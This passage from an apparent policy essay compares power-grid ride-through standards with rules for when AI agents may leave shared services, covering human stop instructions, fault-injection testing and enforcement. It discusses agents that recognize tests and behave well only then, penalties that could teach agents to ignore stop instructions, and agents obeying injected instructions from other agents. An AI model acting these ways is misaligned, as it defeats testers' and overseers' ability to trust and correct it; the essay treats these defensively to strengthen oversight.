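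| Serious harm to people | Waiting would keep a customer from getting urgent medicine | Driving on could injure someone | Must leave |
| Compromised agent or inputs | Its software no longer matches the version its developer signed | Two separate position sensors disagree by over 5 meters for a second | Must leave |
| Irreversible loss | A payment it cannot recall is about to go to an account it cannot verify | Its battery is about to drop below the charge needed to reach a safe place | May leave |
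| Human stop instruction | The customer, developer or payment service tells it to stop | A passenger, police officer or the company tells it to stop | Must leave |

An agent should leave only for the work that gives it reason to leave. The shopping agent may buy the medicine through another provider but has no reason to move its other purchases there. A robotaxi with bad position data should stop using that data to drive and make a safe stop.

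A compromised agent is like a power plant with an internal short circuit, because staying connected makes the fault worse. But an attacker who controls an agent can stop it from reporting the problem. The infrastructure operator and the agent's owner therefore need a way to disconnect it from outside.

Irreversible loss needs the tightest definition, because almost any missed sale is hard to undo. R1 protects equipment but not revenue, and a rule for agents could likewise exclude ordinary lost business. The owner should also have to justify the limit with evidence. In 2016, wind turbines in South Australia were set to disconnect after a certain number of voltage dips, and many of those limits would have failed that test.

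### Stop instructions from people

An agent has to obey a stop instruction from an authorized person even within the must-stay region. It should not first calculate whether stopping would harm the shared system. The person may know something the agent cannot detect, and people need to be able to stop an agent whose own judgment is faulty.

Penalties for leaving could undermine this. In an earlier example, a penalty of 20 kept agents from leaving too soon. If the same penalty applied after a stop instruction, an agent trained to minimize penalties would do better by ignoring the instruction. Developers should therefore exclude human stops from any score for staying connected. The person or company that orders an improper stop should answer for it afterward.

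The rule also has to settle some practical matters in advance:

- It should list who may stop which agents. A passenger can stop one car, but only a few named people should be able to stop a fleet.
- The instruction should specify whether to stop immediately or to reach a safe place first. A robotaxi that receives only "stop" should pull over, unless it is in danger of hurting someone.
- If one authorized person says stop and another says continue, the agent stops until they agree.
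- The agent stays stopped until an authorized person releases it, even if the disturbance ends.

Instructions to proceed differ from instructions to stop because a car should be able to refuse to drive forward if it detects a pedestrian that a remote helper has missed. Before Waymo explained its San Francisco backlog, one outside theory was that its cars had rejected everything their helpers suggested. Cars that did this would need a better way to resolve disagreements, but they could still obey every instruction to stop.

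### Why uncertainty is not an exit

Disturbances make agents uncertain, so a rule that lets agents leave when uncertain would let them leave when the duty to stay matters most. Suppose each of 1,000 agents leaves when its confidence in its next step falls below 90 percent. On an ordinary day, ten might leave, each because of a different problem. In a disturbance, all 1,000 may face the same unfamiliar readings and leave at once.

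Nobody outside the agent can easily check such a claim, either. Grid operators can confirm that they switched a line, but they have no comparable record of an agent's confidence. An owner who wants the agent to leave early could set the confidence threshold high.

Uncertainty should change how an agent works before it changes whether the agent stays. A rule could require these steps:

1. Slow down, and choose actions that the agent can reverse.
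2. Check the doubtful fact against a second source.
3. Put off the doubtful task and continue with the others.
4. Ask a human, but only for a set time, and then follow a fallback chosen in advance.

For example, a shopping agent may not know whether a payment went through. It can look up the payment's reference number, hold that order if it gets no answer, and carry on with other customers' orders. A robotaxi at a dark traffic signal might wait 30 seconds for a helper, then take its turn if the way is clear or pull over if it is not. The fallback matters because many agents may ask for help at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did.

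Some kinds of uncertainty justify leaving. A self-driving car that cannot detect whether someone is in its path has to stop. The rule should define this uncertainty by a condition that others can check afterward, such as a blocked camera or conflicting readings from two sensors, and treat that condition as a danger to people.

### A minimum standard for a robotaxi's safe stop

For a robotaxi, leaving traffic can itself be dangerous. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stop a car makes when it cannot or should not continue a trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for four years to add to this concept a minimum standard that a stop must meet.

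Smith, a legal scholar, bases the argument on what counts as a self-driving car. A level 4 car has to handle its own failures, whereas a level 3 car can rely on a human to take over. If a car waiting for remote help keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, Smith would class it as level 4. If it pauses in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", level 3 is arguably the better label. Without a minimum standard, a company could count almost any stop as a success, including one that blocks an ambulance.

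Smith also noticed that some of the stopped Waymo cars were blocking others, and suggested that companies may need to free certain cars first. A stop that is acceptable for one car can therefore be unacceptable for 50. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed helpers and robotaxis that block roads.

The main objection is that stopping at once is sometimes safest. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. A car with failed brakes or no working sensors could also do more harm by crossing a lane to reach the curb.

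This is a strong argument against requiring cars to pull over every time, but Smith's floor does not have to require that. A careful human driver would also stay put with a person under the car. The floor could instead rank the choices:

1. If the car can steer and has checked that the way is clear, it leaves the traffic lanes.
2. If it cannot reach a safe place, it stops where it blocks the least, away from intersections, railway tracks and fire stations.
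3. If any further movement could injure someone, it stops immediately.

The company would have to show why a car made the second or third kind of stop. A lost connection alone would not be a sufficient reason, since a car that can still sense the road and steer can pull over without a connection.

### False claims and forged triggers

Owners can use any rule that allows or requires agents to leave as an excuse, and attackers can exploit it. An owner who wants its agents to leave a slow service could claim that the service's messages looked suspicious. It could also order all its agents to stop and call this a human decision. The agents should still obey, but the owner should have to justify the order.

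An attacker can remove agents without damaging the shared system. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Online, a forged warning could reach thousands of agents. In the earlier example with a safe limit of 30 percent, an attacker who made 31 percent of agents leave could force the rest out too.

Requiring two independent signs of compromise makes forgery harder. The signs are not independent if a single message could trigger both. If independent signs each give a false alarm in one case out of 1,000, both will do so together in only one out of a million. But if each appears in 95 percent of real attacks, both appear together in only about 90 percent. Requiring two signs is therefore reasonable when a short delay would do little harm, but one should be enough when waiting could injure someone.

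Stop instructions need a different safeguard, because an agent must not question a genuine one. The more agents an instruction affects, the stricter the check on the sender's identity should be. A stop button inside one car needs no password, but an instruction to stop a whole fleet should carry a digital signature that the cars can verify instantly, without contacting a server that may be down.

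Narrow wording also makes a false claim easier to detect. An operator can check whether its service "presented an invalid security certificate for five seconds", but not whether it "seemed unsafe". For each exit, the agent should record the clause it used, the readings that triggered it, the time, and the source of any instruction. It should also send a copy of this record to a system that it cannot alter. If all of one owner's agents report a bad certificate while other agents on the same service receive a valid one, the operator can start by investigating that owner's agents.

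An agent should provide its proof after it exits, as it does under R1, because an inverter has only milliseconds to protect itself and a car about to hit someone cannot wait for approval.

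## Testing agents and checking their conduct afterwards

An agent's record of why it left is useful only after a disturbance. Regulators also need some assurance beforehand, so PRC-029-1 requires plant owners to have evidence that the plant's design complies, such as simulations, engineering studies and protection settings. It also requires recordings from real disturbances, which show whether the plant rode through them.

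NERC rates a design that cannot ride through a disturbance as a violation of "lower" severity, the mildest of four levels, and a plant's failure to ride through a real disturbance as "severe." Design evidence is available before a plant has done any harm, but it is only as reliable as the model used to produce it. Recordings of real disturbances show how the plant actually behaved, though a new plant may have none for years.

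### Errors in models and measurements

Planners' models of the western grid predicted no loss of large-scale solar output from the Blue Cut and Canyon 2 faults. Guttromson and Behnke (2020) explain in *Momentary Cessation* that engineers developed the standard solar models between 2009 and 2014, when few North American inverters paused during faults, so the models had no explicit way to represent a pause.

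In May 2018 NERC asked owners to correct their models. Some inverters used several voltage thresholds with different durations, but the model accepted only one. As a rough workaround, NERC recommended entering the threshold closest to normal voltage, so that any error would overstate the pausing.

Measurements can also miss a withdrawal, as NERC warned about Southern California Edison's readings of solar output, which were taken every four seconds. If an inverter pauses for one second, there is only a one-in-four chance that a reading falls within the pause.

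### What plants record and owners investigate

A companion standard, PRC-028-1, sets out the recordings that plants need. NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources* lists three kinds:

| Recording | Contents | Minimum detail |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | Circuit breakers opening and closing, and inverters' fault codes, alarms and ride-through status | Clocks accurate to 1 millisecond, or 100 milliseconds for inverters |
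| Fault recording | Voltage, current and power around a fault | 3,840 samples a second for two seconds, starting at least two cycles before the trigger |
| Continuous recording | Voltage, current, power and frequency at the main transformer | 60 values a second |

Owners must be able to retrieve the data for 20 days and supply it within 15 days of a request. If a recorder fails, they have 90 days to restore it or submit a repair plan. Inverters in service before the standard took effect must log their fault codes and status only if they can.

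The looser limit for inverter clocks allows two of them to disagree by up to 200 milliseconds, almost five times the length of the Blue Cut fault. NERC's sample log shows one inverter tripping 3 milliseconds before another enters ride-through mode, but that difference is too small to establish which happened first.

Installation will also take years. Ianni's *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals* says that owners must equip half of their existing large plants by the end of 2028 and the rest by January 1, 2030. Until then, regulators will have to rely on design evidence for many plants.

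A third standard, NERC's PRC-030-1, *Unexpected Inverter-Based Resource Event Mitigation*, requires owners to detect any complete loss of output, and any change of at least 20 MW and at least 10 percent of the plant's rating within four seconds. Changes in sun or wind and scheduled changes do not count. Owners then have 90 days to find the root cause and check whether it affects their other plants. If something needs correcting, they have another 60 days to produce a plan or a technical justification for doing nothing. NERC's *Technical Rationale PRC-030-1* (2024) gives owners this duty because they are accountable for changes to the plant.

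A plant that loses 15 MW stays under the threshold, but a hundred such plants would together lose 1,500 MW. PRC-030-1 covers this case by letting grid operators request an investigation. Agents need the same provision even more, because one agent's exit rarely matters and only the infrastructure operator can see the total. The check for shared causes should also be broader than it is for plants, since agents with different owners may use the same client library.

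### Injecting faults into one agent

Evidence about an agent's design would consist of its settings and test results. The main test method is fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause errors and observe how the agent responds. They can start with one agent, then run many copies on one shared service, and finally test how the copies return to it.

For the sample payment rule, a tester could hold the published failure share at 60 percent for 55 seconds, just short of the 60-second limit. The agent should stay and keep making urgent purchases. An agent that never leaves would also pass this test, so in other runs the tester should send a stop instruction or an invalid security certificate and check that the agent leaves.

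*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of single agents over 1,350 runs. A program between each agent and its tools could return errors, wrong values, late replies or nothing. The researchers based the mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public software projects, and tested two sizes of one OpenAI model in three agent frameworks.

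Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet the agents still completed more than 90 percent of their runs. A test that checked only whether agents completed their runs would have missed most of this drop. The larger model withstood faults no better than the smaller one.

In 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, no fault reached the agent, sometimes because the agent never called a tool. A tester who counts such runs as passes will overrate the agent. In the fault mix, 91 percent of faults were permanent and less than 1 percent were single brief failures, because people mostly report problems that persist. A ride-through test needs mostly temporary faults that end just before and just after each time limit.

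### Faults in a team of agents

Faults can also spread between agents that work together. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test for this. According to Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), the researchers injected 15 types of fault by changing prompts, rewriting responses or rerouting messages. When they told one agent to accept another's instructions unconditionally, GPT-5 scored 6.3 percent for robustness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6 percent. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

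*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 100 tasks, three models and more than 29,000 runs. The researchers dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages between agents, or replaced them with old ones. They arranged the agents in three ways: a chain, a supervisor with a worker, and a chain with a second, direct route from the worker to the agent that made the final decision.

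The fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 percent of those failed. Some would have failed anyway. On tasks that succeeded without a fault, the fault caused about 97 percent of runs to fail in the chain and the supervised team, compared with 37 to 62 percent with the second route, depending on the model. The second route helped only if the fault occurred after the worker had sent its results along it.

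Among 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent were silent, meaning that the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2 percent when a message arrived with parts missing.

### Why one agent cannot reveal a cascade

Zhou and colleagues tested one team at a time, so their experiment could not show what happens when many teams overload the same service. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested that situation with simulated coding agents and a simulated model provider that accepted 50 requests a minute. All the agents finished when there were five, but none did when there were 10, 20 or 50. The change was so abrupt partly because each agent gave up at its first unrecoverable error.

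The researchers had seen a milder version of this with real agents. Three of 11 coding agents sharing one account failed because of connection errors, although the provider could have served all 11 in turn. They think starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

A single-agent test leaves out the feedback term, b·x, in the threshold formula x = F(s0 + b·x). Such a test can measure the agent's threshold, and testing many agents separately gives F, the spread of thresholds. But almost no agents have withdrawn during these tests, so x is close to zero. In the earlier example with an initial stress of 0.15 and b = 0.36, separate tests would correctly find that 12.5 percent of agents leave at that stress, but on the shared service all of them would leave.

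To measure b, a tester can run many agents on a copy of the service, force a tenth of them to withdraw and record how much the failure share rises for the rest. If it rises by 3.6 percentage points, b is about 0.36. The tester should repeat this with larger shares of agents withdrawing, because feedback often grows as a service approaches its limit.

Testers can approximate a thousand agents on the full service by running a hundred agents on a copy with a tenth of the capacity. This saves money, but it may miss limits that do not shrink with the copy, such as a provider's cap on requests per minute. A few tests should therefore run at full size.

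*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) offers a partial alternative. It measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines the results in a model of how the agents are connected. Its experiments support the model's predictions about where the spread of errors will be stronger. An operator could use such a model to choose which combinations to test first. But the solar models also combined descriptions of individual devices, and they failed because they left out one behavior.

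### Testing the return

In a recovery test, the tester ends the fault while many agents are waiting, then checks whether the service stays up and whether the agents follow the return steps in the sample payment rule. The tester should also try a service that comes back at half capacity and one that fails again during the return.

The second fault matters because a backup may depend on the same path as the original. Zhou and colleagues added protections that checked for bad information and fetched a replacement. The protected chain succeeded in all 18 runs when a fault corrupted only the first message, but failed in all 18 when the fault also corrupted the replacement.

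AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises developers to run fault-injection experiments at least monthly. It also tells them to write down in advance which fallback should start, how much loss of quality is acceptable and how long recovery may take. Setting these limits first prevents a developer from deciding afterward that a poor result was good enough.

### How many runs are enough

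Suppose an agent leaves too early with probability p in each test run. If the runs are independent, the chance that it never does so in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

After n clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on p, the agent's true rate of leaving early, is the value at which the chance of n clean runs falls to 5 percent. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1 percent. An agent that left early in 1 percent of disturbances would have only a 4.9 percent chance of passing all 300. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs. If the agent leaves early once in 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent.

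Each set of 300 runs covers only one combination of severity and duration. The sample payment region has four time limits, from 20 seconds to ten minutes, and doing 300 runs just inside each limit would take about 72 hours. Testers can shorten this by using several separate copies of the service at once.

Real disturbances are too rare to provide this much evidence. After ten disturbances with no early exit, the upper bound on the early-exit rate is still 26 percent. Only deliberate tests can show within a reasonable time that the rate is low.

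### Why copies are not independent evidence

Running 300 copies of an agent through one simulated outage may be closer to one test than to 300 if the copies share a model and settings.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses a simple model of shared errors that makes the problem clear. With probability ρ, all the copies behave identically, and otherwise they behave independently. The chance that none of n copies leaves early is then

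ρ(1 − p) + (1 − ρ)(1 − p)^n

Suppose ρ is only 0.1 and each copy has a 50 percent chance of leaving early. With 300 copies, the second term is practically zero, but the first is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. Therefore, even if none of the 300 copies leaves early, the test cannot rule out a 50 percent rate with 95 percent confidence, whereas the same result from 300 independent runs would put an upper bound of 1 percent on the rate. Adding copies does not help, because the first term does not depend on n.

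Testers need separate disturbances that start at different times, with different workloads and tasks in progress. Results from repeated runs of one task are also correlated, so Zhou and colleagues resampled whole tasks when they calculated their margins of error.

Testing an agent in 300 varied runs doesn't show how it behaves in a condition that none of the runs includes. Service operators could replay the sequence of errors from past outages, as inverter manufacturers replayed the Blue Cut waveforms. The replays would include bursts of errors and partial recoveries that a tester might not think to invent.

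### The event record

After a real disturbance, an investigator needs to know what each agent sensed and which rule it applied. The following record is an illustration for one shopping agent that switched to another payment provider:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent sensed | Published failure share of 95%, and no answer to its latest call within two seconds |
| Threshold applied | "Above 90%" row, with all 20 seconds used |
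| Random delay | 33 seconds |
| Action | Sent new purchases to the second provider |
| Time of leaving | 14:05:41.2 |
| Time of returning | 14:52:10.6 |
| Clock error | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| Versions | Agent software, client library, model, prompt and settings |

The agent should write a record whether it stays through a disturbance or leaves. PRC-028-1 similarly requires newer inverters to log ride-through as well as trips. Without records of the times it stayed, an investigator could count the early exits but not work out the share of disturbances in which they happened. The operator should keep its own readings so that the investigator can compare what the agent sensed with the actual state of the service.

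These fields help distinguish a common-cause withdrawal from a cascade. If agents with the same library version all left at the same error count, before conditions worsened, they probably shared a cause. If later agents left only after the first exits had raised the failure share past their thresholds, the withdrawal was probably a cascade. PJM and Dominion still disagree about the second wave of the July 2026 event in Virginia, and a log of which rule each data center's controls applied could settle the question.

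The agent's software should write the record at the time of the decision, from the values it used, because a language model's later explanation of its own decision may be plausible but wrong. Complete records also take planning. Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for only about two-thirds of the failures, even in their own experiment. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that produces matching records for runs with and without injected faults, though people still have to compare them by hand.

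### When an update requires a retest

An agent that passes every test can still behave differently after its next update. The developer should repeat the tests after any change that could affect when the agent leaves, what it does while it stays or how it returns. Such changes include a new model, client library, retry limit, timeout or list of substitute services.

Prompt changes are harder to judge because their effect depends on what decides when the agent leaves. If the language model decides, a new sentence such as "stop if anything looks unusual" could change its behavior in every disturbance, so the developer should run the full set of tests. If separate, fixed software enforces the thresholds, a prompt change cannot alter them, so a shorter check may be enough. Thirty runs without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at just under 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence.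 That many runs would catch a serious mistake but not a small one.

Some providers update a model without changing the name that developers use to request it. Developers should request a fixed version where they can. Otherwise, monthly tests would at least limit how long a change goes unnoticed.

Developers should also update a fleet in stages. In the earlier example, the remaining agents could tolerate the sudden withdrawal of up to 30 percent of agents. If a developer first updates a smaller share than that, and waits for it to ride through some small disturbances before updating the rest, a bad update cannot by itself start a cascade.

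### Agents that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI agent's test results could be similarly misleading without anyone intending it. Language models can sometimes tell a test from real use, for example because the customers have invented names or every fault starts exactly on the minute. If training has rewarded an agent for staying connected in tests, it may stay connected when it recognizes a test but disconnect early in a real outage.

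An agent's ability to recognize tests would greatly weaken the sampling calculation. Suppose an agent recognizes 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 300 clean runs, only about 30 provide evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the tester would not know which ones. The upper bound is therefore about 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

Realistic test data and irregular timing make it harder for agents to recognize a test. An operator can also inject brief faults into the live service without warning, affecting few enough agents that the rest could tolerate their departure. The operator should be able to end such a drill at once, and should exclude tasks in which a delay could hurt someone. If agents leave early more often in drills or real disturbances than they did in the laboratory, the developer should treat the laboratory result as unreliable until someone explains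 the difference.

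## Making the requirement binding

Tests and event records achieve little if owners can ignore the results. After the 2016 Blue Cut fire, owners of North American solar plants could ignore most of the advice they received, and more than ten years passed before a full ride-through standard took effect.

### From advice to law for solar plants

In June 2017, NERC responded to the Blue Cut fire by publishing its findings and sending the industry an alert. The alert was a recommendation, the middle of NERC's three alert levels. Companies must acknowledge a recommendation and report what they have done, but they don't have to follow it. NERC's 2018 guideline on the performance of inverter-based plants was also voluntary. Solar plants continued to drop out during faults in California, and later in Texas and Utah.

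In October 2023, FERC issued Order No. 901, which required NERC to write mandatory standards. FERC listed 12 NERC reports on how inverter-based plants had behaved during disturbances and stressed that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016. NERC had until November 4, 2024 to file a standard that required plants to keep delivering current through a disturbance and to recover quickly afterward.

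Companies in the industry vote on NERC's drafts, and they rejected this one several times. The last of these ballots closed on August 12, 2024, less than three months before the deadline. Three days later NERC's board invoked Section 321 of its rules, a special power for when the industry votes down a standard that FERC has ordered. Under this procedure, described in NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered* (2024), NERC had 45 days to hold a public conference, revise the draft and put it to another vote. The board could then adopt the standard with 60 percent support instead of the usual two-thirds.

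NERC filed PRC-029-1 on the deadline. FERC approved it in July 2025 in Order No. 909, and the standard took effect on October 1, 2026.

### Why voluntary measures fell short

Voluntary action fixed the false frequency readings within 14 months because the repair only required changing settings. It did not end momentary cessation, because some plants would have needed new or modified hardware, and their owners would have paid for work that mostly benefited other users of the grid.

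NERC's advice also failed to change how companies designed new plants. Since 2018, NERC had urged owners to set protection as wide as the equipment could safely withstand. At the September 2024 conference, its staff reported that many plants were still going into service with narrower settings. The owners of these plants would have given up nothing by following the advice, but nobody could penalize them for ignoring it.

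NERC enforces its standards only against companies on its register, and many smaller inverter-based plants did not meet the criteria for registration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* describes an August 2025 request to widen the definitions of generator owner and operator to include certain plants that do not connect directly to the main transmission system.

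### The owners' objections in 2024

At the 2024 conference, the owners' main objection was about old equipment. The draft required plants to tolerate a wider range of frequencies than the voluntary standard IEEE 2800-2022 did. Panelists said many plants designed before 2014 could not comply, and one estimated that these plants had a capacity of about 20 GW. Panelists also argued that the case for wider frequency limits was weak because the recent events NERC had presented all involved voltage.

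NERC largely accepted this argument. It narrowed the frequency limits because the stricter ones might have forced many plants to disconnect for rebuilding, and nobody had studied whether the benefit would justify that. The largest solar loss in the investigated disturbances was 1,711 MW, in Texas in 2022. Taking 20 GW out of service would have removed almost 12 times as much, and for much longer. FERC had suggested exemptions only from the voltage requirements, but the final standard also allows them for frequency.

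Owners had less success with two other requests. In an informal poll, 64 percent of voters wanted existing plants to keep the limits in the older standard, PRC-024. NERC refused because those limits required less than most plants could already do. Some panelists also objected that no study supported making plants tolerate frequency changes of 5 hertz per second, but the final standard includes that figure.

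The cost argument was weaker for plants not yet built. When asked about future plants, 90 percent chose the IEEE limits and the other 10 percent chose NERC's stricter draft.

In another conference poll on how to define ride-through, 68 percent preferred a definition that began "Ability to withstand voltage or frequency disturbances inside defined limits". NERC found parts of this wording unclear and adapted a definition that only 16 percent had chosen, under which a plant "remains connected and continues to operate". The difference matters for enforcement because a plant can have the ability to stay connected and still trip. Under NERC's wording, a recording of the plant's output can show a violation.

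### A faster path for data centers

Regulators moved faster on data centers, though NERC's first standards for them do not require ride-through:

| Step | Solar plants | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| First large loss that NERC investigated | August 2016 | July 2024 |
| FERC orders mandatory standards | October 2023 | July 2026 |
| NERC files its first standards in response | November 2024 | November 2026 |
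| FERC approves them | From 2025 | Possibly early 2027 |
| NERC's ride-through duty takes effect | October 2026 | No date yet |

At first, NERC could reach data centers only through the companies that supplied them. In May 2026 it issued an alert at the highest of its three levels. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), the alert required responses from companies that deal with large computing sites and were already registered with NERC. They had to report on their progress by August 3.

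On July 16, FERC gave NERC until December 31 to file standards for "computational loads", a category that includes data centers and cryptocurrency mines. NERC already planned to file by then, but FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) called for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". Six days later, nearly 3,900 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid in Virginia.

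NERC's three standards cover the groundwork. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, summarizes the August drafts:

- **CLO-001** requires engineering studies before a site connects or makes a major change. Owners must disclose their settings for tripping, ride-through and recovery, and update the data at least every 13 months.
- **CLO-002** requires owners to supply operating data and follow grid operators' instructions. Each site's operator must be reachable.
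- **CLO-003** requires disturbance recorders and a process for coordinating protection settings.

NERC learned only after the 2024 Virginia event that many sites disconnected after three voltage dips. If owners disclosed those settings, planners could work out how many sites share a dip counter before the next fault, but they could not use these standards to make an owner remove the counter.

NERC left ride-through for a second phase, partly because technical details are still changing and may differ by region. Meier describes a proposed standard on voltage, frequency and recovery after a fault, and says NERC's board and FERC want it as soon as possible. A NERC working group has recommended using the Texas voltage limits nationwide, with modifications. NERC must give FERC a plan for the second phase by March 1, 2027.

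The first three standards passed their final industry ballot in October 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

### Which data centers count

NERC's registration threshold determines who has to comply. In April 2026 NERC proposed to register sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more. In August it raised these figures to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) reports that the August threshold would cover 86 percent of the 79,502 MW of data center load expected by the end of 2027. A threshold of 75 MW would cover 80 percent.

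The remaining 14 percent is about 11,300 MW, nearly three times the load that left the grid in July 2026. These smaller sites are spread across the country, so a single fault would not affect them all, but a cluster of them near one substation could still matter. NERC adds up the load from all of a site's connections, so an owner cannot avoid registration by dividing the supply among several lines.

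### The Texas rule

Texas already has a binding rule. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, proposed ride-through requirements for large computing sites in November 2025. The state's utility commission approved them on July 9, 2026, and they took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets these voltage limits:

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time | What the site may do |
|---|---|---|
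| Above 1.20 | None | Disconnect |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second | Draw its usual power |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No limit | Draw its usual power |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 seconds | Reduce power in proportion to the voltage drop |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 seconds | The same, or less power if some earlier sites' equipment requires it |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.25 seconds | Reduce power as much as needed to stay |
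| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds | The same, and cooling equipment may trip |

These limits are looser than those for solar plants. At 0.40 per unit, a solar plant must stay connected for 1.2 seconds and keep exchanging current, while a data center must stay connected for only 0.25 seconds and may draw almost no power. This is reasonable because drawing less power during a dip helps voltage recover. The greater danger is that the data center stays on backup power afterward, so the deadlines for its return are strict. After a dip below 0.80, a site must return to at least 90 percent of its earlier consumption within two seconds of voltage recovering, or within half a second if it switched to backup power.

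Several clauses address mistakes from earlier events. The rule states that its limits never require a site to trip, to prevent the misreading that led inverter manufacturers to choose 57 hertz as a trip point. Owners must set protection as wide as the equipment allows. They may not disconnect a site solely because it has counted a set number of dips that it was required to ride through. If the equipment makes a counter unavoidable, the site must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 Virginia line failure caused six in 82 seconds.

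TIEC, a group of large industrial customers, and the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies, questioned whether ERCOT had the authority to regulate electricity customers. TIEC wanted to replace "requirements" with "guidance" and have ERCOT request information from the utilities instead. Other critics doubted that suitable technology was available. ERCOT's board nevertheless supported the rule unanimously, and the commission approved it.

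ERCOT and the Data Center Coalition also disagreed about the cutoff date for exemptions. ERCOT exempted sites that were operating by November 14, 2025, along with some that had signed their agreements and met other conditions by then. The coalition first asked for January 1, 2027, then for June 30, 2026. A later date would have given developers time to sign contracts for unsuitable equipment after learning what the rule would require.

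ERCOT kept the earlier date, but the exemption still covers most of the sites that caused the problem. ERCOT justified the rule by citing many losses of load since October 2022, and any site involved in one before mid-November 2025 was already operating by then. Such a site loses its exemption only if it makes a large enough modification. Texas has therefore done more to limit new risk than to reduce existing risk.

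### PJM and MISO

PJM filed its proposal with FERC on November 16, 2026, and asked for it to take effect on January 16, 2027. New computing sites of 50 MW or more would have to demonstrate compliance before they could connect and operate. Existing sites would have to do so within a year of the effective date or of the start of commercial operation, whichever is later.

PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. It says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July 2026 event if data centers had been following them. That is plausible, because the sites that left the grid were existing ones, which a rule with the Texas exemptions might not have covered. But a year is short if many owners need new equipment, and PJM could face the same objections about old hardware that NERC did.

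MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, had proposed its own requirements by September 2026. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO defines a computational load as a site above 50 MW with at least 25 MW of computing equipment. A factory with a large server hall could therefore count, whereas NERC's definition covers only sites that primarily contain computing equipment.

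The four sets of rules stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | Sites covered | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's CLO-001, 002 and 003 | 50 MW or more, at 100 kilovolts or more | Studies, data, instructions and recorders | Before FERC |
| PJM's proposal | 50 MW or more | Voltage and frequency ride-through | Before FERC |
| MISO's proposal | Above 50 MW, with 25 MW of computing equipment | Reliability requirements, some aimed at data centers | Proposed |
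| Texas rule | Large computing sites, with exemptions for older ones | Voltage and frequency ride-through | In force |

### Tools of enforcement

Enforcement starts with registration, because a regulator has to know who is responsible for a site before it can inspect or fine anyone. Registration also gives the owner a list of duties and deadlines.

Making a requirement a condition for connecting is often the strongest way to enforce it. Before a site connects, its owner needs the grid operator's permission and can still change the design fairly cheaply. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, requires detailed models so it can verify that a site is able to comply, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). However, connection contracts can also lock in a mistake, as California's did when they allowed solar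 plants to stop delivering current during a fault.

Once a site is running, regulators rely on audits, which can reveal a bad setting before a fault does, and on recordings of real disturbances.

If NERC finds a violation of PRC-029-1, it bases the starting point for the fine on two ratings that FERC approved along with the standard. The risk factor reflects how much harm a violation of the requirement could do to the grid, and the severity level reflects how far the owner fell short. NERC can then adjust the fine for factors such as repeated violations or the owner's cooperation. Fines for the worst violations can exceed $1 million a day.

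In Texas, if a site fails to ride through a disturbance, its owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a repair plan and another 180 to carry it out. A site could operate for almost a year with a known fault. If the fault poses an imminent risk to the grid, ERCOT can order the site to disconnect until the owner shows that it can comply, which could leave a data center without grid power for weeks.

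### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters an owner from leaving early only if its expected cost is greater than what the owner saves. Let G be the average saving from leaving early in one disturbance, p the chance that an early exit leads to a penalty, and F the size of the penalty. The condition is

p × F > G

or F > G/p.

Suppose a data center that rides through a dip has a 0.5 percent chance of a server crash that would cost $10 million. Switching to backup power avoids this risk, so the owner saves an average of $50,000 per disturbance. The penalty then has to exceed these amounts:

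| Chance that an early exit leads to a penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 |
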